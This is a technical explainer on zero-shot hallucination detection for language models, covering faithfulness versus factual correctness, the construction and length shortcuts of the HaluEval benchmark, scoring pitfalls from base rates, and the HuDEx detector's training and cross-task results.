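# Zero-shot detection of hallucinations in language model outputs, with and without a source text

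## What a hallucination detector decides, and what "zero-shot" means

Language models sometimes write fluent text that is wrong or made up, which researchers call hallucination. A hallucination detector takes a model's output, with or without the material the model worked from, and returns either a label (hallucinated or clean) or a score for the risk of hallucination. The model that wrote the output is called the generator. Some detectors are small classifiers, and others are statistics computed from the generator's word probabilities. Still others, known as LLM judges, are large language models instructed to look for errors.

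*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 17 datasets, defines hallucination detection as a function G(Q, A) of an input Q and an answer A. The function returns 0 if the answer agrees in meaning with a truthful response to Q, and 1 otherwise. The whole answer gets a single label, though some detectors work on sentences, names or individual claims instead. The definition doesn't specify what "truthful" means, which depends a good deal on the generator's task.

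### Two tasks

A short news passage illustrates the difference. It was first used as an example in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021), a study of errors in summaries, and Ji, Lee and colleagues reuse it in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022). According to the passage, the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after an initial outbreak in 2014. The passage also says that trials of a COVID-19 vaccine are under way, but scientists do not expect it to be ready before the end of the year.

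Suppose a model summarises the passage and writes that the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2021. A detector that has both the passage and the summary only has to compare them, which requires no prior knowledge of Ebola. Summarisation is a grounded task, meaning that it comes with a text that the output must agree with.

Now suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first Ebola vaccine won approval, and it replies "in 2021". The mistake is the same, but the detector has no source text to check it against. It has to know the date already, look it up, or find some sign of a problem in the generator. General user queries like this are open-ended tasks, and they can produce errors much harder to detect than a wrong year. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent Hong Kong bookstore, and a model praises its unique collections.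 To catch that error, a detector has to establish that the bookstore does not exist, and no single reference page is likely to show that.

### Supported and true

Faithfulness requires that the given text support every claim in the output. Factual correctness requires that no claim in the output be false, whether or not the given text covers it. The formal definitions come later, with the prompts that use them. Four sentences that might appear in a summary of the Ebola passage show where the two criteria differ.

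| Sentence in the summary | In the passage | In the world | Verdict under faithfulness | Verdict under factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. | supported | true | clean | clean |
| The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2021. | contradicted | false | hallucinated | hallucinated |
| China has already started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine. | absent | true | hallucinated | clean |
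| The first Ebola outbreak came in 2014. | supported | false | clean | hallucinated |

The sentence about China is true but unsupported. A trial did begin in Wuhan in March 2020, but the passage doesn't mention it. Yet *FRANK* lists almost the same sentence as an example of a factual error, which shows how loosely the field uses the word "factual". The passage supports the sentence about 2014, but both are wrong, because the first known Ebola outbreaks were in 1976. Test sets rarely cover supported but false sentences, because their builders usually assume the reference text is correct.

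An older pair of terms, intrinsic and extrinsic, does not match these two criteria. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents information in the document and extrinsic if it adds information that a reader could not infer from the document. Ji and colleagues say more simply that intrinsic content contradicts the source, while the source can neither confirm nor refute extrinsic content. So the 2021 date is intrinsic and the sentence about China is extrinsic. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that truth is a separate axis, and that "extrinsic to the source" does not mean "factually incorrect".

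How often unsupported content is also false depends on who wrote it. For each of 500 BBC articles, Maynez and colleagues had annotators check five one-sentence summaries, four written by machines and one by the BBC's journalists. The annotators found unsupported content in 73% to 79% of the machine summaries, depending on the system, and in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists' summaries were presumably accurate anyway, since journalists add things they know, such as the year of an election. More than 90% of the machines' extrinsic additions were wrong. Lack of support was therefore a good sign of falsehood in the output of those early systems but a very poor one in the journalists' summaries. A modern generator with broad factual knowledge probably falls between the two, which makes the choice of criterion matter more than it did in 2020.

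The older terms have also changed in meaning, so a score for "extrinsic hallucination" is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) attributes the change to the move from specific tasks to open-ended generation, where often no source text exists. Bang and colleagues redefine extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the generator's training data, and intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with its input. Under these definitions, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date but not hallucinating if it says Tokyo hosted the latest Summer Olympics. A model given a document that puts the 2024 Games on Mars hallucinates if it answers "Paris", although Paris is correct. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives a simpler example in which the context says Google was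 founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the context.

### What a detector can go on

A detector can draw on three kinds of evidence. The first is text alone, which includes the question, the answer, and sometimes other answers the generator gave to the same question, since disagreement among them is a warning sign. The second is text plus reference material, such as a source document or a retrieved web page. The third is signals from the generator itself, either the probabilities it assigned to its words or its internal states, which are the numbers passed between its layers as it writes. Li and colleagues sort detectors by their access to the generator into black-box methods, which use only text, gray-box methods, which use probabilities, and white-box methods, which use internal states. Users of a closed commercial model usually cannot see its internal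 states, so white-box methods mostly apply to models with public weights.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Hallucination Detection Methods in LLMs* (Bestetti, Zhang and Stefanidis, 2026) covers 50 studies of detectors that work on open-ended tasks without a grounding document. Of these, 34 need only the generator's text, and 16 use its probabilities or internal states. Only 11 methods fetch outside knowledge, mostly from Wikipedia, Wikidata or a web search. An LLM judge is the main technique, or an important part of it, in 17 studies, and in 11 of those the judge relies on its internal knowledge. This avoids the work of retrieval, but the review notes that a judge with the same knowledge gaps as the generator may approve a hallucination or produce one itself.

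### How to score one

Five measures recur in this literature. Each treats "hallucinated" as the class the detector is trying to find.

- Accuracy is the share of all items that the detector labels correctly.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of its accuracy on hallucinated items and its accuracy on clean ones, or in the wording of scikit-learn's *balanced_accuracy_score*, the average of recall on each class; 50% is chance.
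- Precision is the share of flagged items that really contain a hallucination.
- Recall is the share of hallucinated items that the detector flags.
- AUROC is the probability that a random hallucinated item gets a higher risk score than a random clean one, which is the definition in Google's *ROC and AUC* applied to this task; 50% is again chance, and no alarm threshold is needed.

A detector can score very well on one measure and poorly on another. In *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark for errors in scientific peer reviews, a fine-tuned model caught all 20 genuine hallucinations in a set of 1,161 conference reviews, a recall of 100%. It also flagged 22.1% of the clean material. If that rate applies per review, the model raised about 250 false alarms, and its precision was about 7%.

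The base rate, the share of test items that contain a hallucination, changes some of these numbers by itself. *HalluScan* (2026) reports F1, which combines precision and recall, for alarm thresholds set in one subject domain and applied in another. Thresholds from domains with many hallucinations gave an F1 of 0.82 to 0.85 in other such domains, but 0.06 on commonsense questions, where only 5 of 200 answers were hallucinated.

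### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, zero-shot means that the model gets an instruction in ordinary language and no worked examples. A detector that uses zero-shot prompting is a general language model with a prompt, such as a request to say whether a summary contains anything that the document does not support. The model has had plenty of training, but not for this job, although how closely its training resembles the job can vary. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) describes a model tuned on more than 60 datasets phrased as instructions, with one type of task left out for testing. One such type was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which is close to what a checker of summaries does. The paper calls the result zero-shot because the model had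 not been trained on that type of task.

In zero-shot transfer, by contrast, researchers do train a detector on labelled hallucinations, then test it on a dataset that was absent from its training. Papers on detectors that use the generator's internals often use "zero-shot" in this sense. *TDGNet* (2026) reports "zero-shot cross-dataset transfer", and *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) has a "zero-shot OOD" setting, where OOD means out of distribution, or unlike the training data. *Zero-Shot Fact Verification via Natural Logic and Large Language Models* (Strong, Aly and Vlachos, 2024) is unusual in distinguishing "zero-shot generalization", where a general model performs a task it never trained for, from "zero-shot transfer", where a detector trained on one dataset is applied to another.

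Mixing up the two senses of "zero-shot" can mislead. In *HuDEx*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on four sets of labelled hallucinations, including the question-answering and dialogue parts of HaluEval, a widely used benchmark. They then tested it on HaluEval's summaries and general user queries, which it had not seen. Their table of zero-shot results puts this detector beside GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, two general models that received only the prompt. The general models' scores show how well they do with instructions alone, while HuDEx's scores show how well training on questions and dialogues carries over to summaries and open queries. The difference between the scores compares two methods, but cannot by itself show that either one generalises.

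A public benchmark described as "unseen" may still have been in the pre-training text of a prompted judge, or of the base model under a fine-tuned detector. The GPT-3 team tried to remove test material from their training text, but a bug left some of it in. Bang and colleagues say that TruthfulQA, a popular set of questions built around common misconceptions, is now saturated because it has entered training data. Researchers can usually vouch only that they did not train on a benchmark themselves.

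### What can be unseen

A trained detector can face novelty of several kinds, and a claim of zero-shot transfer should name the one it tested.

- The dataset: the task stays similar, but other people collected and labelled the items.
- The task: HuDEx goes from questions and dialogues to summaries, and *TDGNet* from mathematics to trivia.
- The generator: in *HalluPeer*, detectors trained on errors that the model Qwen3-32B had written into reviews then faced errors from Mistral and Llama models.
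- The subject domain: *When Answers Stray from Questions* trains on general-knowledge questions and tests on BioASQ, a biomedical set.
- The kind of error: *HalluPeer* also moves from synthetic hallucinations, errors written into a text on purpose, to mistakes that reviewers really made.

Most tests change several of these at once, so the cause of a drop in accuracy is hard to identify. Some tests change little. HuDEx is tested on summaries and user queries, which are new tasks, but they come from HaluEval, the same benchmark as half of its training sets. The training and test data may therefore share quirks from how HaluEval was built.

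That is also why a held-out split does not count as zero-shot. Machine learning researchers usually shuffle a dataset, train on most of it and test on the rest. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes how models with near-human scores on such random splits turned out to rely on simple heuristics that failed elsewhere. Shuffling spreads a dataset's quirks over both portions, so a detector can raise its test score by learning them. Lee and colleagues report results on the held-out portions of their four training datasets in a separate table from the zero-shot results.

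In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found a quirk of this kind in RAGTruth, a set of model outputs with human labels. The dataset covers question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into prose. For one generator, Llama-2 7B, annotators had found hallucinations in 86% of the data-to-prose outputs, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. The researchers therefore tested a rule that ignores the output and flags everything from the data-to-prose task, and it had an AUROC of 0.71. ReDeEP, a leading detector that uses the generator's internal states, had scored 0.73 on the same test set. Within the individual tasks, it scored only 0.64 on answers, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-prose, where chance is 0.50. With a different generator, Llama-3 8B, and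 settings tuned on RAGTruth, it scored 0.50 on another dataset, Dolly.

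## How the HaluEval test sets were built and what a score on them means

*HaluEval* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) combines two different tests, with 35,000 items in total. For 30,000 of them, covering question answering, dialogue and summarisation, ChatGPT wrote the hallucinations on instruction. The other 5,000 are ordinary ChatGPT responses to general queries, and people then checked those responses for errors.

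### Errors that ChatGPT wrote to order

Li and colleagues built the 30,000 task items from three older datasets, taking 10,000 items at random from each. HotpotQA has questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia page, OpenDialKG has conversations with a matching store of facts, and CNN/Daily Mail has news articles with summaries.

ChatGPT received each item's background text and correct output, with an instruction to write a plausible but false version. The instruction described several patterns of error and gave examples. In a dialogue example, a user asks who directed *The Dark Knight*, and the false reply replaces the correct answer, Christopher Nolan, with Steven Spielberg.

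ChatGPT wrote two wrong outputs for every item, one from a single complete instruction and one through a conversation that taught it the instruction piece by piece. It then picked one of the two for the benchmark. The examples it was given for this choice each paired a right output with a wrong one and selected the right one. Since both outputs in the real cases were wrong, ChatGPT would pick whichever looked more like a right one.

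This step makes the test harder, but it probably also adds wrong labels. If one of the two attempts were correct, the judge would tend to choose it, and HaluEval would list a correct answer as a hallucination. Li and colleagues report no human check of the 30,000 items and acknowledge that the generated ones still need quality control.

Some of the patterns are also odd definitions of hallucination. Just over half of the false answers to questions (5,102 of 10,000) follow a pattern in which the answer is too general or too specific, which does not make it false. Among the summaries, 2,614 follow a pattern defined as true but unsupported content. The example for that pattern is a news story about a neglected chameleon found at "Marl Park". The hallucinated summary places the animal in "a Cardiff park". But the summary marked as right also contains "Cardiff Bay", and Cardiff does not appear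 in the story as printed in the prompt, so both summaries fail a strict test of faithfulness.

For each test item, Li and colleagues chose at random whether to show the detector the correct or the false output. The base rate of false outputs in the three task sets is therefore about 50%.

### Errors that readers found

The general set uses ChatGPT's own answers to queries, with no false versions written on purpose. The queries come from the 52,000 instructions used to train Alpaca, a small chat model from Stanford. ChatGPT answered each instruction three times, and Li and colleagues measured how similar the three answers were in meaning. They kept the 5,000 instructions with the least similar answers, treating disagreement as a warning sign of hallucination.

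Three people then judged a ChatGPT response to each query, with a search engine to help, and the majority decided the label. They came from a group of thirty whose labels on trial items had agreed best with the researchers' own. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained anything unverifiable, false or irrelevant, which is a broader criterion than factual correctness. Agreement was high, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.811, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The labellers found hallucinations in 977 responses, or 19.5%.

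The abstract presents that percentage as the rate at which ChatGPT hallucinates, but it applies only to queries chosen because their answers were inconsistent. This selection should raise the rate, but it may also favour creative requests, where three good answers can differ completely and there is little to get wrong. Stories are among the five most common topics in the set.

Hardly any of these items can have started as something people typed into a chatbot, though Li and colleagues call them "general user queries". In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) say they made the instructions by giving OpenAI's text-davinci-003 samples from 175 human-written pairs of instructions and outputs and having it write more like them. This cost less than $500. Some of the instructions make little sense, such as a request for a chart comparing India's and China's economic growth "between 1998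 and 1998" and an instruction for a text-only chatbot to "retrieve the oldest photo of a cat".

The later *HaluEval-Wild* (2024) uses real user queries from ShareGPT, a collection of about 100,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. It selects difficult queries, partly by looking for replies that contain phrases such as "I'm sorry, but". The queries are not a random sample of what users ask, so neither it nor HaluEval can supply the base rate of hallucinations a deployed detector would face.

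Later papers often confuse HaluEval's two parts. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) describes the 10,000 question-answer pairs as human-annotated, with labels "derived from real LLM outputs". *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests, says the low-similarity selection was used for the three task sets, but it was used only for the general set. The *HaluEval* documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, lists the three task sets and says they include human-annotated samples. Every hallucination in the task sets is synthetic, but these descriptions could lead a reader to take the score as evidence about mistakes that models make unprompted.

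### What a constant answer scores

The majority baseline is the accuracy a detector reaches by always giving the more common label. A detector that always answers "no hallucination" is right on 4,023 of the 5,000 responses in the general set (80.46%) and on about half of the summaries. The table lists the accuracy of both constant answers alongside the original 2023 results, in percent.

| Detector | General | Summaries | Dialogue | Questions |
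|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Always "no hallucination"* | 80.46 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
| *Always "hallucination"* | 19.54 | about 50 | about 50 | about 50 |
| text-davinci-002 | 80.42 | 47.77 | 60.81 | 60.05 |
| text-davinci-003 | 80.40 | 48.07 | 68.37 | 49.65 |
| ChatGPT | 79.44 | 58.53 | 72.40 | 62.59 |
| Claude 2 | 75.00 | 57.75 | 64.73 | 69.78 |
| Claude | 73.88 | 53.76 | 64.83 | 67.60 |
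| GPT-3 | 72.72 | 51.23 | 50.02 | 49.21 |
| ChatGLM (7B) | 30.92 | 48.57 | 44.41 | 47.93 |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 20.46 | 49.55 | 43.99 | 49.60 |
| Vicuna (7B) | 19.48 | 45.62 | 46.35 | 60.34 |
| Falcon (7B) | 18.98 | 42.71 | 29.08 | 39.66 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 9.54 | 20.63 | 17.55 | 6.68 |

No model in the table beats the constant answer on the general set. The two best, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, fall short of it by two and three responses out of 5,000. On summaries, both score about 48%. A detector that ignored its input would score almost the same on both sets, so the gap between the scores is not evidence that these models are much better at checking open queries than summaries.

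The accuracies don't prove that the two models always answered "no", since a detector with real skill can get the same accuracy if it raises enough false alarms. For example, ChatGPT's accuracy of 79.44% would correspond to a balanced accuracy of 49% if it caught no hallucinations and 87% if it caught all of them. The paper also gives a second accuracy for ChatGPT on the general set, 86.22%, in a table of ways to improve its performance, and doesn't explain the change. The first figure is below the majority baseline and the second is above it.

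Llama 2, Falcon and Vicuna score about 20% on general queries, close to what always answering "hallucination" would give. Their low scores may reflect a strong default to that answer, just as the text-davinci models' 80% scores reflect a strong default to the opposite one. Alpaca does worse than either constant answer in every column, most likely because it often failed to reply with a usable yes or no. It scored 9.54% on queries taken from its own training instructions.

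The other three columns are easier to interpret because their base rate is about 50%. With 10,000 items, the random error is around half a percentage point, so ChatGPT's 72.40% on dialogue is well above chance. The conditions still differ, since models judging summaries were given the document, while models judging answers and dialogues had to rely on what they had learned in training. Li and colleagues also tried adding retrieved facts and reasoning steps, with mixed results. Their prompts for the three task sets included worked examples, so these scores are not strictly zero-shot.

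### One detector on two sets

Suppose a detector catches 70% of hallucinations and clears 80% of clean items, whatever the task. Write *p* for the base rate, *r* for the share of hallucinations caught and *s* for the share of clean items cleared. Then

accuracy = *p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

precision = *p* × *r* / [*p* × *r* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *s*)]

With *r* = 0.70 and *s* = 0.80, only *p* differs between the two columns below.

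| Measure | Balanced set, such as the summaries | General set |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 19.54% |
| Accuracy | 75.0% | 78.05% |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Precision | 78% | 46% |
| F1 | 74% | 55% |
| Majority baseline | 50% | 80.46% |

In the general set, the detector catches about 684 of the 977 hallucinations and wrongly flags about 805 of the 4,023 clean responses. More than half of the responses it flags are therefore clean, yet its accuracy is three points higher than on the balanced set. Although the detector's ability is the same on both sets, general queries would appear slightly easier than summaries if a study reported accuracy, and much harder if it reported F1.

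This detector also scores below the majority baseline on the general set, although it is more useful than one that never flags anything. A detector beats that baseline only if it correctly flags more items than it wrongly flags, which means its precision must be above 50%. At a base rate of 19.54%, the share of hallucinations it catches must be more than 4.1 times the share of clean items it flags. A detector that catches 70% of hallucinations can therefore wrongly flag at most 17% of clean items. On a balanced set, any detector that flags hallucinated items more often than clean ones beats the baseline.

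Plain accuracy is rarely misleading when the test set is balanced. *aiXamine* defines its HaluEval score as the percentage of prompts classified correctly, and uses only the three task sets, which are balanced. It would be misleading to compare that score with an accuracy from the general set, which is not balanced, or to average the two.

### Length and authorship

A balanced test can still contain a shortcut, a feature unrelated to truth that separates the two labels. *Chainpoll* (2023), which presents a detection method of the same name, rejects HaluEval as a test set. It reports that the false answers in the question set average 66 characters and the correct ones only 14. About 90% of the correct answers are under 25 characters long, compared with 5% of the false ones.

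Given those two percentages, a rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more would catch 95% of the hallucinations and leave 90% of the correct answers unflagged, for an accuracy of about 92.5% on a balanced test. Claude 2, the best model in the question column, reached 69.78%.

The length gap probably comes from the writing instruction, which let ChatGPT's false answer run about five words longer than the right one. Five extra words make little difference in a summary, but the correct answers in the question set are often just a name, so a false answer could be three times as long and still follow the instruction. ChatGPT seems to have exceeded even that allowance, because a gap of 52 characters is about nine words. The example that Li and colleagues print to illustrate the set doesn't show the gap. It asks for the party of the man who opened a theatre, and the right answer ("Conservative")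 and the false one ("Labour Party") are both 12 characters long.

Two papers measure the same shortcut in other ways. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) finds that word count alone separates faithful from hallucinated answers with an AUROC of 0.970 on HaluBench, a collection that includes 10,000 HaluEval answers. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (2026) tests the rule of always choosing the shorter of two candidates, one right and one wrong. On HaluEval, this rule picks the right candidate 95.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

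The second of these papers does not name the subset it used, but its figures suggest it was the question set. It found that the right answers were shorter by 11.6 tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) on average. English text averages four or five characters per token, so this closely matches the 52-character gap in the question set. Summaries written under a five-word limit probably would not differ this much. The 95.9% applies only to the subset used, not to HaluEval as a whole.

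*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* points to a second shortcut. People wrote HaluEval's correct answers and a model wrote the incorrect ones, so a classifier could learn to distinguish human from machine writing instead of true claims from false ones. A bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words in an answer but ignores their order, separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.966. That figure does not isolate the effect of authorship, because longer answers contain more words and the classifier can also pick up on length. Either shortcut was reason enough for the researchers to leave HaluEval out of their tests.

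### When length is a real signal

Length can also predict errors that nobody planted. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) had two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer questions from three standard datasets, none of them HaluEval. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. The researchers compared several elaborate detectors with measures based only on length, including the average length of ten answers to the same question.

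For Mistral, average length had an AUROC of 0.713 over the three datasets. That beat Eigenscore, a method based on the model's internal states, at 0.694, and came close to semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies, at 0.732. For Llama, average length scored 0.721, Eigenscore 0.747 and semantic entropy 0.773. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, so part of its success may come from length.

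For these results, the answering model first saw five example answers. Without the examples, the score for average length fell to 0.680 for Llama and 0.645 for Mistral, while semantic entropy stayed at 0.760 and 0.712. Length is therefore a strong baseline, but it doesn't match the best method. Some of the signal for Llama may also come from refusals, which the study counted as hallucinations. Llama refused about a fifth of the questions in two of the datasets, and a refusal is longer than an answer that gives only a name or a date. Refusals can't explain the result for Mistral, which seldom refused.

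Answer length seemed to predict hallucination far better when the researchers labelled answers with ROUGE, an older method. ROUGE measures how much of its wording an answer shares with the reference, and many studies count an answer as hallucinated if it scores below 0.3. This penalises extra words even when they are true. For example, if a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is just "1813", a full sentence naming Jane Austen and 1813 gets a low score. The length of a single Mistral answer, given without examples, had an AUROC of 0.908 with ROUGE labels and 0.644 with GPT-4o-mini's labels. The researchers also had people judge 200 answers on which the two methods disagreed, and these judges agreed with GPT-4o-mini much more often. So a shortcut can come from the labels as well as from the way someone writes the test items.

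A longer answer tends to be marked as hallucinated more often, partly because it makes more claims and one false claim is enough. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being false, 5% of one-claim answers would contain an error, compared with about 40% of ten-claim answers. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests further causes, such as models adding new mistakes when they elaborate to keep a wrong answer coherent.

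Hallucination does not always rise steadily with output length. *HalluCXR* (2026) studies models that describe chest X-rays, and finds that length alone predicts hallucination with an AUC of 0.782. Hallucinations appeared in 59.1% of the shortest fifth of outputs, 34.6% of the next fifth, and 97.3% of the longest fifth. The high rate among the shortest outputs came largely from one model that writes very little.

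Length alone gives an AUROC of roughly 0.65 to 0.72 in ordinary question answering when the labels are reasonably good, but 0.97 on HaluEval's question set. Most of the difference presumably comes from how ChatGPT wrote the false answers.

Researchers can control for length in two ways. *FlashAttention with Statistics* keeps equal numbers of faithful and hallucinated answers at every word count, which brings the AUROC of length on HaluEval down to exactly 0.500 but leaves only 1,108 of the 10,000 answers. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) keeps all its items, which are not from HaluEval, and tests its detector within four bands of length. The base rate rises from 45% in the shortest band to 70% in the longest, but the detector's AUROC stays between 0.955 and 0.980, so length can explain little of the result. The AUROC drops to 0.865 among the longest tenth of outputs, though that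 figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 31 items.

### What carries over from one subset to another

A detector trained on HaluEval's questions is likely to learn to flag long answers. If it applied the same cut-off of about 25 characters to summaries and general responses, it would flag nearly all of them, scoring about 50% on the summaries and about 19.5% on the general responses. Researchers would learn from this drop that the length shortcut had stopped working, but very little about how hard the new tasks are.

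Authorship is more likely to carry over as a cue to summaries, because in all three task sets the correct output comes from the original dataset and the false one from ChatGPT. A detector that has learned to recognise ChatGPT's style on questions and dialogues could therefore do well on summaries without checking any claim against the document. To rule that out, the test would also need correct summaries by ChatGPT. The style cue is useless on the general set, where ChatGPT wrote all 5,000 responses, and a detector that still relied on it would wrongly flag correct responses throughout.

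A detector can also carry over the base rate of its training data. If it was trained on balanced data, where half the items contain a hallucination, it will tend to flag too many responses in the general set, where only one in five does, unless someone adjusts its threshold. This lowers its accuracy even if it ranks the responses by risk as well as before.

A general model that receives only a prompt has not learned these shortcuts from HaluEval's labels. ChatGPT scored 62.59% on questions, thirty points below the 25-character rule, which suggests that it made little use of length. The shortcuts therefore complicate Lee and colleagues' comparison of HuDEx with GPT-4o. HuDEx was trained on ChatGPT's false versions, which may help it on summaries but could hurt it on general queries.

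## Training a detector on some tasks and testing it on others: HuDEx and ANAH-v2

HuDEx, the detector that Lee and colleagues trained on two of HaluEval's four parts and tested on the other two, also explains its verdicts.

### The training data

The two HaluEval parts, questions and dialogues, both come with background knowledge. The other training sets are FaithDial and FactCHD.

Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022) built *FaithDial* by having crowdworkers correct conversations from an older dataset, Wizard of Wikipedia, in which one person asks about a topic and another answers from a short Wikipedia extract but often strays from it. In one conversation, a user who is afraid of sharks asks whether the other speaker surfs. The extract only defines surfing, but the reply begins with "I absolutely love to surf". FaithDial counts this as a hallucination because the extract doesn't support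 it, and the corrected reply explains that a bot can't surf. So people made the errors in this dataset, and some of the statements counted as errors are not false in any ordinary sense.

In *FactCHD*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write true and false answers using facts from knowledge graphs and fact-checking datasets. ChatGPT also wrote an explanation for each label, and human annotators removed faulty items. The detector receives only the query and the response.

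| Training set | Training items | Test items | Author of the hallucinations | Background knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 9,000 | 1,000 | ChatGPT, on instruction | yes |
| HaluEval dialogue | 9,000 | 1,000 | ChatGPT, on instruction | yes |
| FaithDial | 18,357 | 3,539 | people | yes |
| FactCHD | 51,838 | 6,960 | ChatGPT, on instruction | no |

Two of these counts, all taken from Lee and colleagues, look doubtful. Chen and colleagues give 51,383 training items for FactCHD, so someone probably swapped two digits. The FaithDial count matches the 18,357 correct replies that *HalluDial* (2024), another dialogue benchmark, took from the same dataset, so it is probably the number of replies before Lee and colleagues dropped the generic and uncooperative ones and split the rest into original and corrected versions. In any case, FactCHD supplied the largest share of the training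 data, probably more than half.

### Explanations and tuning

HaluEval and FaithDial have labels but no explanations, so Lee and colleagues used Llama 3 70B to write them. The model gave its own verdict with each explanation, and they kept an item for training only if this verdict matched the dataset's label. About 95.3% of the outputs had the right format, and 98.3% of those matched the label, which left 93.7% of all outputs.

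That level of agreement is surprisingly high. When Llama 3 70B later worked as a detector on the test portions of the same datasets, it agreed with the labels on 82.7% of the questions, 71.8% of the dialogues and 47.9% of the FaithDial replies. The most likely reason for the high agreement is that the prompt for explanations already contained the correct label, though Lee and colleagues don't confirm this. If it did, the filter only removed cases where the model contradicted a label in its prompt, and most of HaluEval's mislabelled items would have passed it. People also checked a sample of the explanations, roughly 4,000 judging by the stated margin of error, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many were faulty.

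Lee and colleagues then tuned Llama 3.1 8B on detection and explanation together, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. Where a layer multiplied its input *x* by a weight matrix *W*, it now computes

*Wx* + *BAx*

If *W* is a *d* × *d* matrix, *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *d*. For example, with *r* = 16 and *d* = 4,096 (the width of Llama 3.1 8B), *B* and *A* together have about 131,000 entries, compared with 16.8 million in *W*. The paper doesn't give the *r* used for HuDEx. So few added entries can teach a model a task and a format, but HuDEx's general knowledge still comes mostly from its base model. Lee and colleagues call this dependence a key limitation when there is too little source material to check against.

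GPT-4o graded the explanations out of six for factuality and clarity. HuDEx scored higher than Llama 3 70B on HaluEval's dialogues (4.53 to 4.26) and questions (4.82 to 4.57) but lower on FaithDial (4.63 to 5.04). There was no version trained on labels alone, so it is unknown whether learning to explain made HuDEx a better detector. A later detector, *FaithLens* (2025), is also first trained on filtered explanations, but adds reinforcement learning that rewards both a correct verdict and a good explanation.

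### Scores on familiar and unfamiliar data

All the scores below are accuracies in percent. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B received the same prompts as HuDEx, without the training.

| Test set | In HuDEx's training? | HuDEx | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | yes | 89.6 | 86.6 | 82.7 |
| HaluEval dialogue | yes | 80.6 | 72.5 | 71.8 |
| FactCHD | yes | 70.3 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
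| FaithDial | yes | 58.8 | 50.6 | 47.9 |
| HaluEval summaries | no | 77.9 | 61.9 | 69.55 |
| HaluEval general queries | no | 72.6 | 78.0 | 76.2 |

HuDEx scores highest on all four datasets it was trained on, as expected, but some of its scores are less impressive than this lead suggests. For example, it scores 89.6% on questions, while a cut-off on answer length would score roughly 92.5%.

HuDEx's score of 58.8% on FaithDial may be no better than it would get by giving the same answer every time. Lee and colleagues don't give the class balance, but Dziri and colleagues found hallucinations in 71.4% of the original replies and judged 20.9% faithful. The rest are presumably the generic and uncooperative replies that HuDEx's training left out. Nearly all the corrected replies count as clean. On those figures, a detector that called every reply clean would score between 56% and 61%, depending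 on whether replies that needed no correction appear once or twice.

On the unseen summaries, HuDEx beats Llama 3 70B by 8 points and GPT-4o by 16. On the unseen general queries, GPT-4o does best and HuDEx does worst.

### Does the summary score show generalisation?

Lee and colleagues present the zero-shot results as evidence of adaptability. But ChatGPT wrote both the false summaries and most of the hallucinations in HuDEx's training data, so HuDEx may have detected the false summaries by ChatGPT's style.

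A detector can do much worse on errors from models other than the one that wrote its training errors. *Controlled Automatic Task-Specific Synthetic Data Generation for Hallucination Detection* (2024) compares the two cases. On conversations from OpenDialKG, the source of HaluEval's dialogues, a tuned Llama 2 13B had an F1 of 0.977 on errors from the model that wrote its training errors and an average of 0.651 on errors from other models. The drop varies widely, though, and the detector listed as Mixtral-Large lost only 0.011. HuDEx is closer to the Llama detector in size and family.

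*Grounding Probes* (2026) tests detectors on HaluEval after training them only on RAGTruth. The detectors are small classifiers that use the internal states of a separate model as it reads the text. Their AUROC was 0.837 to 0.943 on HaluEval's questions, 0.682 to 0.804 on its dialogues and 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries. Scores were lowest on the summaries even though RAGTruth includes summarisation.

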